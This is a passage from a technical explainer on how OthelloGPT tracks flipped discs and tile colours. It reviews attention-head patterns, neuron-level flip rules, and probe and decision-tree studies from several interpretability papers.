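The bracket is always positive because each term is smaller than the one before it. So $s$ always has the sign of the latest change, even though older changes still contribute to it. For example, suppose Black opens with D3 and turns D4 black, then White replies with C3 and turns D4 white again. White's flip contributes $-a_0$ and Black's contributes $+a_1$. The total is negative, which correctly marks D4 as YOURS from Black's point of view.

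This derivation is an inference from the rules of Othello, which Nanda and colleagues did not test. It fails after a pass, because the players no longer alternate, and it needs a default for starting discs that have not been flipped yet. It also requires the model to have already computed which tiles each earlier move flipped, which depends on the board at that point. The model could do this by refining its estimates over successive layers. One layer roughly estimates the flips for every move in parallel, the next layer's attention uses those estimates to compute more accurate colours, and its MLP uses the colours to improve the flip estimates. Errors in both the FLIPPED and board probes fall from layer to layer, as this process would predict. But eight layers might not be enough to resolve a long chain of interdependent flips exactly.

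### Heads that attend by turn

For the derivation to describe OthelloGPT, its heads would have to treat even and odd distances differently. Many do. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* sorted the heads of a separately trained model of the same size by which moves they attend to:

| Layer | Odd distances: moves by the player about to move (%) | Even distances: moves by the player who just moved (%) | Other patterns (%) |
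|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 78.3 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 73.4 |

Heads that attend by turn are the majority in layers 1 to 5, where the board probes approach their best accuracy, and a minority in the last two layers.

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) traces how one such head comes to attend to the opponent's moves in a much smaller Othello model, with six layers and a width of 128. The head's preference for these moves came mainly from the position embeddings, which encode how far into the game each move is, and from early features for the colour of the disc just played. Both indicate who played each move.

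### What the heads carry forward

To see what these heads write in OthelloGPT itself, Jim Maar (2025) passed the probe directions for a tile through each head's $V$ and $O$ matrices and measured how far the result pointed towards YOURS or MINE for the same tile. He expected heads that attend to even distances to keep the earlier label and heads that attend to odd distances to reverse it, and the results largely matched. Of the directions he tried, FLIPPED had the largest effect on the colour written, even after he removed its overlap with YOURS.

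The attention patterns also roughly match the form the derivation requires. They hardly varied between games, with an average variance of 0.0007 over 200 games, and most heads gave less weight to more distant moves. Different heads wrote colours for different regions of the board.

One of Maar's examples follows a tile he calls D3, which is D4 in standard notation because he counts from 0. Black flipped the tile to black at move 16. At move 19, with Black to play next, the board probe read the tile as YOURS (white) going into layer 1. Before the effect of move 19, it should have been MINE, because the flip was an odd number of moves back (three). Layer 1's attention changed the reading to MINE, and tracing the heads' output back to earlier positions supported the idea that the flip at move 16 caused the change.

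White had captured the tile again at move 19. Layer 1's MLP then wrote both FLIPPED and YOURS for it, mostly through a single neuron, L1N1411 (neuron 1411 in layer 1). Judging by its weights, this neuron fires when a disc lands on F5, G6 or H7 and captures the diagonal back to C2, which is already YOURS. The reading therefore went from YOURS to MINE and back to YOURS within one layer. It was correct at the start only by accident, because the model had not yet properly registered either flip.

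To test how much this account explains, Maar reduced the residual stream to its average plus its components along FLIPPED, MINE and YOURS in 64,000 games, then ran the attention layers on the result. For occupied tiles, the colours read from their output matched those read from the real attention output 81.8% of the time, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and tile. With FLIPPED as the only board feature, the overall match was 76.8%.

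These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret without a baseline. Guessing between two colours at random would match half the time, and the average residual stream alone might do much better, because some tiles usually have the same owner at a given stage of the game. Maar does not report that score or the result of the reverse test, which would remove only FLIPPED and count how many colours change. If the heads can copy most colours from earlier MINE and YOURS readings, they may not need FLIPPED, even though it is nearly sufficient on its own.

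Maar prefers to describe the heads as copying previous colours, giving more weight to recent flips. In this version, each earlier position supplies a colour for the tile, and the flip marks where the older colours stopped being valid. He calls this a rough approximation of something more complicated. He also left out the direction for a newly placed disc, which the last-change rule would need.

He and colleagues found a similar division of labour in their smaller model. In one position after move 8, a layer 2 feature combined the colours of six tiles from three different moves. One head carried information from White's moves 6 and 8, and another carried information from Black's move 7 and reversed the labels. The information from move 8 included a disc that White had just flipped, which layer 1 had already registered. They suggest that attention inevitably brings back some outdated colours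 and that flip features often compensate for them. But their three main contributors explained only a small part of the feature's activation, and they present the circuit as a case study.

*othello gpt 1* (2025) reports that, in a model trained on 6-by-6 Othello, linear probes could recover the previous board almost as accurately as the current one. If the same is true of OthelloGPT, its FLIPPED probe could be combining the previous and current boards, which the probe results alone don't rule out. The post also rejects move-by-move updating as a complete explanation because it would take 31 layers even on the smaller board.

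### How the model detects a flip

Attention can gather information about discs from earlier moves, but whether a disc flips depends on several discs in a line. The MLPs are well suited to computing this because their neurons can respond to a combination of discs without responding to each disc alone.

He et al. found direct examples using dictionary learning, which breaks activations into sums of a few directions from a large learned set. One feature in layer 0's MLP corresponded to a move on a particular tile that flips the disc above it, and another to a move that flips the disc to its right. Similar features appeared in the MLPs of layers 1 to 3. This is useful independent evidence because dictionary learning uses no labels for boards or flips, whereas a FLIPPED probe can find only what its labels specify.

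They are narrower than the FLIPPED probe, though. Each combines a particular move with a particular direction, whereas the probe has one vector per tile for flips caused by any move. The probe may therefore be summing many smaller features.

He and colleagues also traced how the model detects a flip in one case, where three consecutive moves had put white, black and white discs in a line. Layer 0's attention combined the three moves with information about who had played them, and layer 1's MLP acted as an AND gate, registering the middle disc as flipped only when all three were in place.

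Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) propose that OthelloGPT computes colours with many local rules of thumb. Their main example is neuron L1N421, which they analyse in *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron moves B4, C4 and D4 towards YOURS. (They letter the rows and number the columns from 0, so these four tiles are E1 to E4 in standard notation.) The rule doesn't need to check D4 because it is one of the four starting tiles and so is always occupied.

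The rule requires discs on the line but ignores their colours, so it does not test whether the new disc captures any of them. In 13 of the 50 games examined, playing A4 did not leave both B4 and C4 as YOURS. In six of these, one of the two tiles was empty and the neuron did not fire. In the other seven, at least one was MINE and the neuron fired anyway, pushing the board representation in the wrong direction. Later computation corrected the mistake, and the affected tiles settled on MINE somewhere between layers 1 and 4. *From States to Dynamics* describes this as a circuit for the flanking rule, but that overstates what the neuron computes, since its firing does not depend on who owns the discs.

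Lin and colleagues also traced how the model determines whether B4 is occupied. Three heads in layer 0 detect whether B4 is among the earlier moves. If it isn't, neuron L0N377 fires and suppresses L1N421. The whole rule accounts for only 20 to 25% of the change in one tile's reading between layers 0 and 1, in the game where they found it. Two other neurons that slightly shift the readings of tiles in the same line supply another 30% of the MLP's direct contribution, which fits the idea that the model combines many overlapping rules.

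### Maar's test of the flipping neurons

L1N1411 seems to implement a tidier version of such a rule, since its activation appears to depend on the colours along its diagonal. Maar tested whether neurons like it could explain flipping in general. Each of his rules specified a YOURS end tile, a direction, and the number of MINE discs between the new disc and that end tile. He assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was more than 0.17 higher when the rule applied.

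For each move, he kept only the neurons assigned to the rules that applied and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. He then checked whether the reduced layer gave the same result as the original layer for the tiles whose FLIPPED reading changed in the original. As a baseline, he replaced every neuron's activation with its average. Keeping the rule neurons did no better than this baseline except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that much of the MLP remained intact.

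Maar had expected the test to succeed and takes the result as mild evidence against Lin and colleagues' proposal. He is cautious because he tested only one family of rules and his threshold may have let in too many neurons. He also does not rule out a bug, since he had thoroughly checked his code on only one example, L1N1411, where the method worked.

The test also doesn't quite match the proposal. L1N421 responds to a move and to occupied tiles, not to an exact number of opposing discs, so Maar's rules describe it poorly. If the model relies on crude rules that often misfire, it needs other neurons to cancel the mistakes. Maar's test removes those neurons unless they match a rule that applies. The result is strong evidence against a small set of clean flip detectors working alone, but much weaker evidence against a large set of overlapping, error-prone rules.

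### Decision trees and flipped tiles

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* searches for rules more systematically by fitting a decision tree to every MLP neuron. Each tree predicts how strongly its neuron fires, using up to four yes-or-no tests in a row. The tests can cover the state of any tile, the latest move, or whether that move flipped a given tile. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

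That figure is of little use for understanding flips, because layers 5 and 6 mainly contain neurons that detect legal moves. The earlier layers build the board, and fewer of their neurons fit simple trees. A result for a single tile, G2, is more relevant. Of the four neurons whose trees best matched "G2 is flipped", two wrote that G2 is YOURS, and the other two did something else involving G2.

The update hypothesis predicts neurons like the first two, but they don't confirm it, because the trees used the true flips from the game as inputs, not the model's FLIPPED direction. A neuron could match "G2 is flipped" because it reads FLIPPED from an earlier layer, or because it computes the capture from the discs around G2. Checking whether the neuron's input weights point along G2's FLIPPED direction, and then removing that direction from its input, would distinguish these explanations.

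Single neurons may also be the wrong unit to study. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the MLPs of a 6-by-6 Othello model with sparse features and fitted trees to them. In layer 0, 58.1% of the features matched a tree with an F1 score above 0.99, but only 1.8% did in layer 5. Trees fit raw neurons less well, which Zhang attributes largely to neurons that mix several meanings. The same mixing could have hurt Maar's test, since averaging out a neuron removes all its effects, including those unrelated to its best-matching rule.

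### When would the model read FLIPPED?

These studies agree that attention brings in information from earlier moves, largely sorted by player, and that MLPs combine it to detect captures. They differ on how neatly individual neurons divide up that work. None of them shows a neuron reading FLIPPED at the latest move to change a tile's colour. In Maar's example, L1N1411 writes FLIPPED and YOURS together, so the colour doesn't have to be computed from FLIPPED. L1N421 also writes YOURS directly.

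The better-supported role for FLIPPED is as a record that later moves can use. Once the board is correct, the flips add nothing to the prediction of the next move, but attention can use them to compute tile colours several moves later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers some indirect support by comparing an ordinary Othello model with one trained "myopically", where positions learn to predict their own next move but not to prepare information for later ones. The myopic model represented the board much worse. However, it also trained less stably and predicted moves less accurately, so the worse representation may have other causes, and the paper did not probe for flips.

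A record of flips kept for later moves could still affect the current move. Attention heads can attend to the current move, which is zero moves back and therefore even, so a later layer could turn FLIPPED into YOURS for a tile that the latest move captured. The FLIPPED edit could then work without relying on its overlap with YOURS.

Maar's example suggests a way to test directly whether the heads use the record of the flip at move 16. One could take the part of the tile's FLIPPED direction that doesn't overlap with any colour direction and subtract it at that move only, after layer 0. If the heads use the record, layer 1's attention at move 19 should then shift the tile less strongly towards MINE. An edit of the same size at a move that did not flip the tile should have much less effect.
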